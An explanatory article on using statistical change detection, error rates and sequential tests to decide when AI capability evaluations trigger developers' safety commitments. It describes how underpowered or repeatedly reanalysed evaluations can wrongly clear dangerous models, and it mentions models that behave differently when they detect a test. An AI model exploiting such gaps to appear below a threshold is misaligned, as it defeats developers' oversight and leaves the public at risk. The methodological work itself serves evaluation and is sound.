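# Statistical change detection for triggering AI safety commitments

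## If-then commitments and the evidence that triggers them

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated protective action if a stated condition comes true. In AI safety, the condition is usually that a model has acquired a dangerous ability, and the action is a safeguard such as tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), limits on what users can get out of it, or a pause in development. The level of ability at which the promise applies is the capability threshold. Nobody can directly observe that a model has reached this threshold. Developers run tests whose noisy results accumulate over months, and someone has to decide when those results are enough to act on. The rule for making that decision is the trigger. Statistical change detection, which grew out of factory quality control and is closely related to methods used in clinical trials,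 provides ways to judge from noisy observations over time whether something has changed, and to work out how often such judgements will be wrong.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it at length in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In his worked example, the condition, which he calls a tripwire, is that a model could coach a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer of such a model may deploy it only if a determined actor would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should neither deploy the model nor store it.

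If-then commitments are appealing partly because people who disagree about the future can agree to the same one. Someone who expects a dangerous ability next year can expect safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little beyond testing. Painter (2025), policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made the same point in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. But the commitment depends on both sides being able to tell when the condition has been met, which is harder than the simple if-then form suggests.

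Karnofsky describes an experiment that would settle whether the model in his example can help a novice build a weapon. Researchers would recruit determined people without expertise, give some of them the model and the rest only search engines and textbooks, and count how many in each group built a weapon. Nobody can run this experiment, and a laboratory study with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen is closer to feasible but slow and expensive. When he wrote, most of the evaluations that developers ran were much simpler. They consisted of questions about chemistry and biology, which are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions probably cannot coach someone through building a weapon, but one that passes may or may not be able to. He therefore suggests leaving a buffer, so that the promised action starts when tests suggest the ability is near rather than waiting until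 it is plainly there.

### What developers count as evidence

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts, found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025. That year, several developers announced that a new model had set off an early-warning alert, or that they could not rule out that further evaluation would show that it had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Neither announcement establishes that the model has the ability. An alert is an easily obtained first signal that prompts closer testing, and "could not rule out" means that the evidence is not enough to exclude the ability. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached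 the company's highest level of cyber capability.

The frameworks mostly don't specify how much evidence should produce an alert or remove one. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff set "alert thresholds" for each Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google's term for a capability threshold. An alert threshold should flag a model if it might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. This definition sensibly ties the safety buffer to the pace of progress and the time between tests, but it doesn't yield a number, and expert opinion counts as well as test scores. When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL. If staff judge that the risks remain acceptable and that capabilities "remain distant from a CCL", the response may include moving the alert threshold. This will sometimes be right, because some tests turn out to be too easy, but outsiders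 have little way to tell whether Google has corrected a false alarm or just made alerts harder to trigger.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to a statistical design. Every covered model goes through automated evaluations with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance as signs that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. "Deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, can then check the result. The scores are only one input to the decision. A group of senior staff uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to make a recommendation to the company's leadership. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

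Anthropic has moved furthest away from fixed numbers. Its original 2023 policy included a commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and a sixfold buffer in training scale between a tested model and the next threshold. In October 2024 the company dropped both the buffer and its prespecified evaluations. It committed instead to making an affirmative case that each model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds, and the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept similar wording. No version gave a figure for "sufficiently far". In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for AI research ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Later that month it rewrote the whole policy. In the version in force since July,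 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic admits that it cannot yet say in any detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It has also loosened the action it promises, by separating its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to follow alone.

Vague thresholds are common beyond these three companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On quantitative thresholds for risk, 8 of the 12 scored 10% or below. The typical threshold used a phrase like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". However, Bengio and colleagues list two smaller frameworks, from xAI and Magic, that tie their thresholds to benchmark scores.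 These triggers are easy to check, but their usefulness depends on how well the benchmark tracks the danger.

Anthropic's reasons for its retreat deserve some weight. In its policy's changelog, Anthropic explains that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be too strict, that the most accurate tests change often, and that the science of evaluation is too immature to predict how large a buffer should be. Painter described the same difficulty from outside the company. METR had built AI research tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and language models already performed about as well as the humans had in their first two hours. It is becoming hard to write tasks that models reliably fail. Meanwhile, companies kept asking METR which evaluations could stand in for each tripwire.

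This argument is a good reason not to name the tests years ahead, but it doesn't justify leaving open how sure one must be. A developer could state today what chance of missing a real crossing and what chance of a false alarm it will tolerate, then choose tests later that meet those figures.

### Three different things to detect

In the current frameworks, "the model can do X" covers at least three kinds of condition, which call for different statistics.

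Most thresholds concern the ability of a single model. OpenAI's threshold for biology, for instance, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. The model stays the same during testing, while evaluators learn a little more about it from each further trial on a task. Detection delay here is measured in trials, or in the weeks it takes to run them.

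After release, what a system does in the world can change even when its weights do not. Users discover new prompts, someone attaches better tools, or the company alters the product around the model. OpenAI therefore treats any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and Google draws on monitoring after release. Painter suggested basing some conditions on usage data or incident reports. Such data keep arriving indefinitely, and the process producing them may change at some moment, called the change point. The task is to detect this change soon after it happens. A detector that runs for long enough will usually raise a false alarm, so it is useful to know its average run length, which is how long it runs on average before raising one.

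Some conditions concern the pace of AI progress rather than any particular system. One of OpenAI's criteria for its highest level of AI self-improvement is that a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. Anthropic has a threshold that depends on a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Detecting an acceleration requires a trend and a departure from it, and each new generation of models adds about one data point. A company that tests every model thoroughly and finds nothing alarming could still miss that models are arriving twice as fast.

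### Two ways to be wrong

All three problems use the same basic terms, which a small example can introduce. Suppose a developer has 20 independent tasks that serve as a proxy for some dangerous ability. Experts consider a model safe enough if its long-run success rate on such tasks is 50%, and over the threshold if the rate is 70%. The null hypothesis is the assumption kept unless the data provide strong evidence against it, here that the rate is 50%. The alternative hypothesis is the competing assumption that the test should be able to detect, here that the rate is 70%.

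If the trigger fires at 15 or more successes out of 20 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 50% will set it off by chance about 2% of the time, which is a false alarm. A model with a true success rate of 70% will set it off only about 42% of the time. This is the test's power, the probability that it fires when it should. In the other 58% of cases, the trigger does not fire even though the model is over the threshold, which is a missed detection. Lowering the cutoff to 14 successes raises the power to 61%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate to almost 6%. With only 20 tasks, changing the cutoff reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A larger test can reduce both. With 100 tasks and a cutoff of 59, the false-alarm rate is about 4% and the power is around 99%.

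So a low score on a small test is weak evidence that a model is below the threshold. The developer in the example could truthfully report that the evaluation "did not show" a crossing, and a 70% model would get that report more than half the time. Painter pointed out this gap by contrasting exploratory testing with a real attempt to put an upper bound on a model's ability by giving it harder and harder tasks until it fails.

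The example also gives "could not rule out" a fairly exact meaning. Reversing the burden of proof makes the null hypothesis that the model is over the threshold, at 70%. To reject it with at most a 5% chance of error, the developer needs a score of 10 or lower. Scores of 15 or more indicate a crossing, scores of 10 or lower rule one out, and scores from 11 to 14 do neither. A 50% model scores too high to be cleared about 41% of the time. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic treated a model as over a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below. The LessWrong post *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) noted that this happened with Claude Opus 4. Such a rule produces many false alarms in order to keep missed detections rare. It also gives the developer a reason to build larger and better tests, because uncertainty counts against the developer.

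Adding more tasks reduces noise but does not correct a biased test. Karnofsky names two sources of bias. Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort with prompts, tools and training to bring out what a model can do, lowers the scores and causes missed detections. Memorised answers to similar problems raise the scores and cause false alarms. The percentages above assume that neither is present, which is a generous assumption for a real evaluation. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* raises this objection to the frameworks in general, but credits Anthropic with conceding that no test can be fully trusted to reveal everything a sophisticated model can do.

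The remaining term, detection delay, is the time, or the number of trials, between the condition becoming true and the trigger firing. A one-off test either catches a crossing or misses it. When testing continues, a crossing missed in March may be detected in June, and the delay matters because of what happens in the three months between.

### Why looking again changes the odds

Looking at the results more often can shorten the delay. Medical researchers have long had a strong reason to do this. As the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* explains, convincing evidence about a treatment may exist well before a trial's planned end, and until someone looks, patients may go on receiving the worse treatment. But an ordinary significance test keeps its stated error rate only if the analyst looks once.

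Suppose an evaluator uses a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, which raises an alarm when the running average is more than 1.96 standard errors from its value under the null hypothesis, in either direction. If the evaluator checks the results only once, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. But if they repeat the test on all the data so far after each new batch of equal size, and stop at the first result beyond 1.96, every check is another opportunity for the average to cross the threshold by chance. The alarm then stands even if later data would have brought the average back.

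Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect for binomial, normal and exponential observations in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). For normal data, the probability of a false alarm is about 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Ten tests on entirely separate data would give 40%, but successive looks share most of their data, so the probability grows more slowly. It still approaches 100% as looks are added, because the running average, measured in standard errors, will eventually cross any fixed threshold. For a trigger that responds only to high scores and has a 2.5% false-alarm probability at the first look, the probability reaches roughly 7% after five looks.

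For an AI developer, the five looks might be five monthly reviews of a growing set of results on one model. If the model is at the null value, the trigger described as a 5% test still has about a one in seven chance of firing during those reviews. Looking more often also detects real crossings sooner, but part of that gain comes from using a laxer test than the stated 5%.

The inflation is more dangerous when the burden of proof runs the other way. Suppose a company must rule out a crossing before it can release a model without extra safeguards, and it keeps reanalysing the growing data until the result is "ruled out". Each analysis is another chance to clear a model that should not be cleared, so the chance of a missed detection rises above the company's 5% limit. Because only low scores can clear the model, the whole 5% lies on one side, and the chance of wrongly clearing a model exactly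 at the threshold rises to about 13% after five analyses and about 18% after ten. Commercial pressure encourages this repetition, which can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

The classical correction is to use a stricter threshold at each look. McPherson showed in 1974 that, with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each one keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, according to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. He also stressed that researchers should fix the number and timing of the looks in the protocol before the trial begins. Drug trials can usually meet that condition, but AI developers mostly cannot, or at least do not. Anthropic changed its own testing interval from three months to six in 2024, and Google reserves the right to run its early-warning evaluations more often if progress speeds up. In Google's case, the number of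 looks depends on what earlier looks have shown, and a correction calculated for ten scheduled analyses does not cover that.

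## Turning a commitment into a testable statement

A stricter cutoff or a larger sample helps only once the developer has said exactly what its tests are counting. Anthropic ran into this problem in April 2026, in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. One of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, CB-2, concerned models able to "significantly help" threat actors create weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. The company conceded that on "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already did so, because they make such people more productive in general. It had meant a much larger change, such as a group would get from continuous access to a world-leading expert, and it judged that the model fell short of that. The published sentence allowed both readings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records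 that the company had updated the threshold by August.

A testable statement leaves less room for this. For the ability to guide someone through making a known pathogen, it might look like this:

> Given search tools and up to $500 of computing per attempt, the model writes a complete laboratory protocol for a harmless stand-in virus, with no error that two independent virologists consider fatal, in at least 1% of fresh attempts.

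The numbers are invented, but each phrase settles something that "significantly help" leaves open.

### The choices behind the statement

The quantity measured here is the success rate of a model working alone. For a commitment about helping people, the relevant quantity may instead be how much the model changes their success rate. Suppose novices complete a task 2% of the time with a search engine and 4% of the time with the model. The model doubles their success rate but adds only two percentage points. A developer that promises to act on "meaningful uplift" could justify using either figure, unless it specifies in advance whether the threshold is a ratio or a difference and which tools the comparison group gets.

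The unit of a trial determines how many observations the evaluator has. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) distinguishes prompts from campaigns. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, adjusting each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Kaur's example of an unclear unit is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model gave an answer more harmful than a fixed refusal. That supports an estimate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive answers, and readers of the card can't calculate the rate per answer because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

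Even separate prompts may not be independent trials. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that gets one of them wrong tends to get the others wrong too. If each template has m prompts whose answers have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials shrinks by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory OpenAI test built on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. If results from the same academic are similarly easy or hard to predict, the effective number of trials is between seven and 21.

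Similarly, running one task many times measures how reliably the model does that task but gives little information about how it does on others. In a February 2026 report summarised by Future Ethics, the US standards agency NIST distinguished benchmark accuracy, which is the score on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is the score on the wider range of questions that the set represents. A capability threshold nearly always concerns the wider range.

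The success rate depends partly on which scores count as a success. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked over a dozen experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. A median of 2 or more would be a meaningful signal of the lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns known weapons. A score of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would be a meaningful signal that the model might plausibly have reached CB-2. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4. Two biology experts gave a 3, so the same conversations would have included some successes if a 3 had counted as one.

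Scores also depend on elicitation effort. Anthropic removed the model's safety refusals where necessary, supplied tools, rewrote prompts after failures and reported the highest score from several versions of the model. Such efforts can still fall short. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post about a later model, estimates that human participants in an RNA design task had 2 to 10 times more resources than the model Anthropic compared them with, whose allowance of a million tokens cost about $50. It recommends a larger allowance, or results showing how the score changes with the budget. Scores at several budgets are more useful than a single score because they show whether the model had stopped improving by the time it reached its limit.

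The remaining number is the threshold rate, 1% in the example. Developers rarely publish one. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticises companies for reporting results, often strong ones, without explaining why those results indicate safety. A sensible rate depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. At 1% per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, while at 0.1% the chance is about 10%. The rate also depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker can run 100 candidate exploits and see which one works, but someone with 100 virus protocols, 99 of them flawed, would find it much harder to identify the one that works.

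### Showing danger and ruling it out

The statement still leaves open what the developer will do when there is little evidence, which depends on which hypothesis carries the burden of proof. If the developer promises to act when danger is shown, it assumes that the success rate is at most 1% until the data make this hard to believe. A developer that promises to act unless danger is ruled out instead assumes that the rate is at least 1% until the data make that hard to believe.

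Suppose the developer runs 200 independent attempts and accepts a 5% chance of error. It needs at least six successes to show danger, because a model with a success rate of exactly 1% would get five or more slightly over 5% of the time. Even zero successes would not rule danger out, because a model with a 1% rate has a 13% chance of producing none. Any result from zero to five successes therefore neither shows danger nor rules it out. With such a result, the developer does nothing under the first promise but applies the safeguards under the second. A developer that makes the second promise and plans only 200 attempts will apply the safeguards whatever the result.

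Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4 followed the second kind of promise. Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, the company has placed less emphasis on whether a test can "rule in" or "rule out" a threshold, and gives an overall judgement instead. It judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it decided, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 either, and kept an earlier release's biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the version for general use.

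*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds with Mythos 5, although it considered only the lower one crossed, and proposes intermediate warning levels for such cases. Keeping the safeguards on was the cautious choice, and the LessWrong reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably had not reached CB-2. But without a stated burden of proof, outsiders cannot predict what level of uncertainty will lead Anthropic to add or remove a safeguard.

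### What a clean result rules out

The number of trials needed to rule out a given success rate follows from a short calculation. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it fails all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs enough trials that a model with a 1% rate would come out clean at most 5% of the time:

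0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Ruling out a rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence takes at least 299 clean trials. For a threshold rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995. The rule of three approximates this calculation: n clean trials rule out rates above roughly 3/n.

The formula can also be solved for the upper bound after n clean trials. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the exact bound as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. The bounds below use an α of 5%.

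| Clean trials | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

These figures can be applied to Anthropic's expert panels. If a dozen experts all withhold the top grade, and they are like independent draws from the pool of qualified people, the upper bound on the share of that pool who would give it is 22%. This is below the company's one-third threshold, so the Mythos Preview result is some evidence about whether the threshold was met. For Mythos 5.1, only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons, according to the LessWrong review. Even if all three withheld the top grade, most of their colleagues might still award it.

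If the test requires zero successes, a safe model can fail by bad luck. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the 1% limit, will have at least one success in 299 trials about 26% of the time. A larger test that allows one success makes this less likely. Ruling out a 1% rate then takes 473 trials, and the model with the 0.1% rate passes 92% of the time. The developer has to choose between these designs beforehand. If it plans 299 trials, sees a success and then extends the test to 473, a dangerous model gets two chances to pass. Sequential tests, the subject of the next section, account for such extensions.

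*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats a claim of absence as a one-sided test, in which the evaluator must reject the hypothesis that the success rate is at or above a safety threshold. The paper derives exact tests for any number of successes, a sequential version that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent, and corrections for testing several capabilities at once. It applies these tools to published data and finds that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent were statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

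Their finding does not mean that the models were dangerous. For instance, an evaluation with 50 clean trials leaves open any rate up to 5.8%, so it cannot support a policy that depends on a rate below 1%, even if the model's true rate is zero. Scores are often reported without statistics, which makes such gaps easy to miss. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* reported that only 16% of the benchmark studies it reviewed used statistical methods when comparing models.

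### How far a clean result should shift belief

The 95% in these bounds means that the test would wrongly clear a model at the threshold at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a model that passed is safe. Calculating that probability requires an estimate, made before the test, of how likely the model is to be safe, and a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another.

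Kaur's paper starts from this ratio. It compares two hypotheses, that the rate of harmful outputs is elevated or that it is acceptable, with the acceptable rate usually set at half the elevated one. The same arithmetic applies to successes on a dangerous task. With a fixed testing budget, a single result can shift the odds between the hypotheses only so far. Kaur calls this limit the evaluation's evidential ceiling, and each evaluation has one for evidence of safety and another for evidence of danger. On a fixed set of n prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a clean result, with no harmful outputs. Its likelihood ratio is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ, where p is the elevated rate, and relabelling or aggregating the scores afterwards cannot extract more evidence from it.

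A clean run is much weaker evidence when p is small. Suppose someone starts with even odds between a 1% rate and a 0.5% rate. A clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, has a likelihood ratio of 0.07 and should leave them about 7% confident in the higher rate. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and they should still be about 44% confident in the higher rate.

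This leads to a minimum certifiable rate, below which no benchmark within the trial budget can provide a chosen amount of evidence. For a budget of N independent trials and a target likelihood ratio of τ, the minimum is approximately −2 ln τ / N when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. With 100,000 trials, it is about one in 72,000 for a modest target of halving the odds, and about one in 22,000 for cutting them tenfold. Kaur argues that for harms rarer than this, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The argument is conditional, because nobody has good measurements of how rare the most catastrophic outputs are. The minimum also depends on the choice to compare a rate with half that rate, which makes the two hard to distinguish, but it would fall only by half even if the acceptable model never failed.

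The paper also calculates when a clean result is stronger evidence than one containing a single failure (here, one harmful output). For AdvBench, the two are equally strong at an elevated rate of 0.13%, and the clean result is stronger above that rate. At 1%, the clean result carries 3.8 bits of evidence and the single failure carries 2.8, where each bit is a factor of two in the odds.

With 520 prompts and a 1% failure rate, one expects about five failures, so finding only one is evidence for the lower rate, as Kaur notes. A single failure points towards danger only if the higher rate is below about 0.27%. A clean run therefore outweighs opposing evidence from a single failure only in the narrow range from 0.13% to 0.27%.

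The comparison also concerns how often a model does something, while many commitments concern whether it can do it at all. For those commitments, one reproduced success is close to decisive, while a benchmark with no successes is very weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly describes evaluations as establishing lower bounds on capability. If a commitment uses the word "can" without specifying a rate and an elicitation budget, a single success can easily trigger it, but no number of failures can rule out the capability.

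Kaur extends the formula from fixed prompts to any method of bringing out a behaviour, including skilled attackers who adapt as they go. Let q₁ be the probability that the method succeeds against a model with elevated risk, and q₀ the probability for an acceptable one. When the method fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a single failed campaign cuts the odds of elevated risk ninefold. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts for the same reduction at a rate of 0.1%.

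Now suppose that q₀ is 85%, meaning the attackers usually succeed against acceptable models too. Five failed campaigns would then provide less evidence than a single failed campaign did before. If both rates are 90%, a failed campaign provides none. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the attack success rate that testers commonly report is a poor guide to how informative a test is. That rate corresponds to q₁ alone, and the evidence depends on the gap between q₁ and q₀.

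Measuring the gap takes extra work. To estimate q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model already known to have the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability in them. Estimating q₀ is harder still, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. And if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a problem discussed in a later section, a q₁ measured on a cooperative control will be too high. Still, if a developer reports "our testers found nothing" without an estimate of q₁, readers can't tell whether the model is safe or the test is poor.

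### Tripwires, limit evals and proxy tasks

These calculations all concern success on test tasks, which may have little to do with success at the real-world activity. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tries to connect the two. He proposes that a good tripwire should rest on a plausible threat that is hard to guard against, and describe an ability that might arrive fairly soon. The ability should carry at least a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. The description should be specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that someone could in principle run within a year or so.

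The limit eval for basic biological weapons tests whether a model can walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. For cyberattacks, professionals typical of a moderately resourced state programme would use the model to attempt the kind of attack that only top programmes have managed, against organisations that had agreed to be targets. Such tests are slow and expensive. Karnofsky wants them as a backstop in case abilities advance quickly, and as a reference point for designing cheaper ones. A cheaper test can use any task that a model would have to manage to pass the limit eval, since a model that fails that task would presumably fail the limit eval too.

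Kaur's formula shows why this works for a while and then stops. Suppose 99% of dangerous models would pass a written virology test, and so would 30% of safe ones. Failing the test then lowers the odds that a model is dangerous 70-fold, while passing raises them only about threefold. Once models improve and 95% of safe ones pass too, a pass is almost no evidence of danger, and so few models fail that the test can rarely help rule danger out.

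Even a hard proxy may not track the danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives reliance on proxy tasks as one reason it is difficult to tell whether a model has definitively reached a threshold. Anthropic's April system card lists factors that separate its measurements from real-world risk, including hands-on laboratory knowledge and the difficulty of acquiring materials. A model could pass every test and still be of little use to a terrorist who lacks that knowledge or can't get the materials.

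That possibility mainly undermines a promise to act when danger is shown, because it makes a pass weak evidence of danger. Karnofsky accepts that a model might pass a limit eval without having the tripwire ability. But he argues that the developer would have no practical way left to check, so it should assume a strong possibility that the ability is present and act. A developer could instead commit from the start to act if a model passes the limit eval. This would cause some false alarms, but everyone could tell whether the condition had been met.

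A promise to act unless danger is ruled out has the opposite weakness, because a dangerous model may fail the proxy and so appear safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* warns that real applications may bring out much higher performance than controlled tests. In Kaur's mathematical version, a clean result on one set of inputs puts no upper limit on the rate for a different set without some assumption connecting them. More trials on the same inputs don't solve this problem. Suppose a safe model always comes out clean, and evaluators see a 10% chance that a dangerous one would too, however long they tested it, because their tasks miss whatever makes it dangerous. At a 1% threshold, 299 clean trials would then cut the odds of danger about sevenfold, instead of 20-fold if the tasks were certain not to miss the danger. Ten times as many trials would cut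 the odds tenfold, which is the most that testing on the same tasks could achieve.

Evaluators can reduce doubt about a proxy by testing it. Similarly, medical researchers accept a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood measurement, in place of survival only if it predicts survival in the patients concerned. To test a virology proxy, evaluators could give its tasks to people who have done comparable laboratory work. If many of these people fail, a model's failure is poor evidence that it lacks the ability.

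Doubt about a proxy also matters less when a model is far from the threshold. *Safety Cases* (2024) treats arguments that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe as conservative only when developers demonstrate a large margin of safety, since later tools and modifications may make the model more capable. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly advises less confidence in such arguments as results approach the threshold. If a model cannot answer the textbook questions, a somewhat inaccurate proxy will rarely change the conclusion, but if it answers them all and narrowly fails a simulated laboratory project, the conclusion depends almost entirely on how well that project represents the real work.

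## Testing one model as results arrive

Laboratory studies, expert gradings and long agent tasks produce results one at a time, and the answer is sometimes clear well before the last trial. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) published the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which lets evaluators stop at that point while still controlling the rates of false positives and false negatives.

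Most of this section uses one example. Suppose a developer considers a model acceptable if it succeeds in 5% of attempts at a dangerous task, and over the capability threshold if it succeeds in 15%. The developer will tolerate a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a missed detection. The attempts are independent, and the model doesn't change during testing.

### Wald's test step by step

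The evaluator keeps a running likelihood ratio, which compares a 15% success rate with a 5% rate. It starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.15/0.05 = 3, and each failure multiplies it by 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.895. After every trial the evaluator compares the ratio with two boundaries, which depend only on the accepted chance of a false alarm, α, and the accepted chance of a missed detection, β:

upper boundary = (1 − β)/α = 0.95/0.05 = 19

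lower boundary = β/(1 − α) = 0.05/0.95 = 1/19

The evaluator keeps running trials until the ratio either reaches 19, which fires the trigger, or falls to 1/19, which clears the model. Three successes in a row at the start fire the trigger, because they take the ratio to 27. Clearing the model takes at least 27 trials, because each failure lowers the ratio so little that one success offsets about ten failures.

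Nobody needs to calculate the ratio during testing. As *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) shows, Wald's boundaries are straight lines when expressed as a count of successes. After n trials in this example, the trigger fires at 2.43 + 0.092n successes or more, and the evaluator clears the model at 0.092n − 2.43 or fewer. That gives a table that anyone can check:

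| Trials so far | Clear the model | Keep testing | Fire the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | not yet possible | 0–3 successes | 4 or more |
| 20 | not yet possible | 0–4 | 5 or more |
| 30 | 0 successes | 1–5 | 6 or more |
| 60 | 3 or fewer | 4–7 | 8 or more |
| 90 | 5 or fewer | 6–10 | 11 or more |

Every sequence of results that fires the trigger is at least 19 times as probable at a 15% rate as at a 5% rate. These sequences should have a total probability of about 95% at the 15% rate, so their total probability at the 5% rate is at most 95%/19, which is 5%. This is why the boundary is 19, and the same argument in reverse gives the lower boundary.

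The result is slightly conservative, because each success triples the ratio, so the success that takes it past 19 usually takes it well past. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, calculated the exact properties of the test for this same pair of rates. Lowering the upper boundary from 19 to about 13 would raise the false-alarm rate to 5%, and the lower boundary would hardly need to change.

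The number of trials the test takes, on average, is the evidence needed divided by the evidence from an average trial, both measured in logarithms. At a 15% rate, the average trial adds 0.15 × ln 3 + 0.85 × ln 0.895 ≈ 0.070. The test ends at ln 19 about 95% of the time and at −ln 19 the other 5%, an average of 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.070 gives about 38 trials. At a 5% rate, the average trial subtracts 0.051, so the test takes about 52 trials.

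A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 90 trials by the usual normal approximation. Novikov and colleagues give an exact figure of 93, with the trigger firing at nine or more successes. The sequential test therefore needs about 59% fewer trials when the model is over the threshold and 44% fewer when it is acceptable.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test with error rates at least as low as the SPRT's needs at least as many trials on average, both when the null hypothesis is true and when the alternative is. Such a test therefore can't finish sooner on average on dangerous models by taking longer on safe ones. Wald's figures of 38 and 52 are floors for any test with these error rates. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) shows that the SPRT exceeds its floor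 only because of variation in how far the ratio overshoots the boundaries.

### When the true rate is neither 5% nor 15%

The test is proven optimal only when the model's true rate equals one of the two rates the evaluator specified, and a real model is unlikely to match either exactly. If the true rate lies between them, the test still ends in a decision, but the decision is less predictable. By Wald's approximation, the trigger fires for 20% of models with a true rate of 7%, 50% at 9.2%, 61% at 10% and 82% at 12%.

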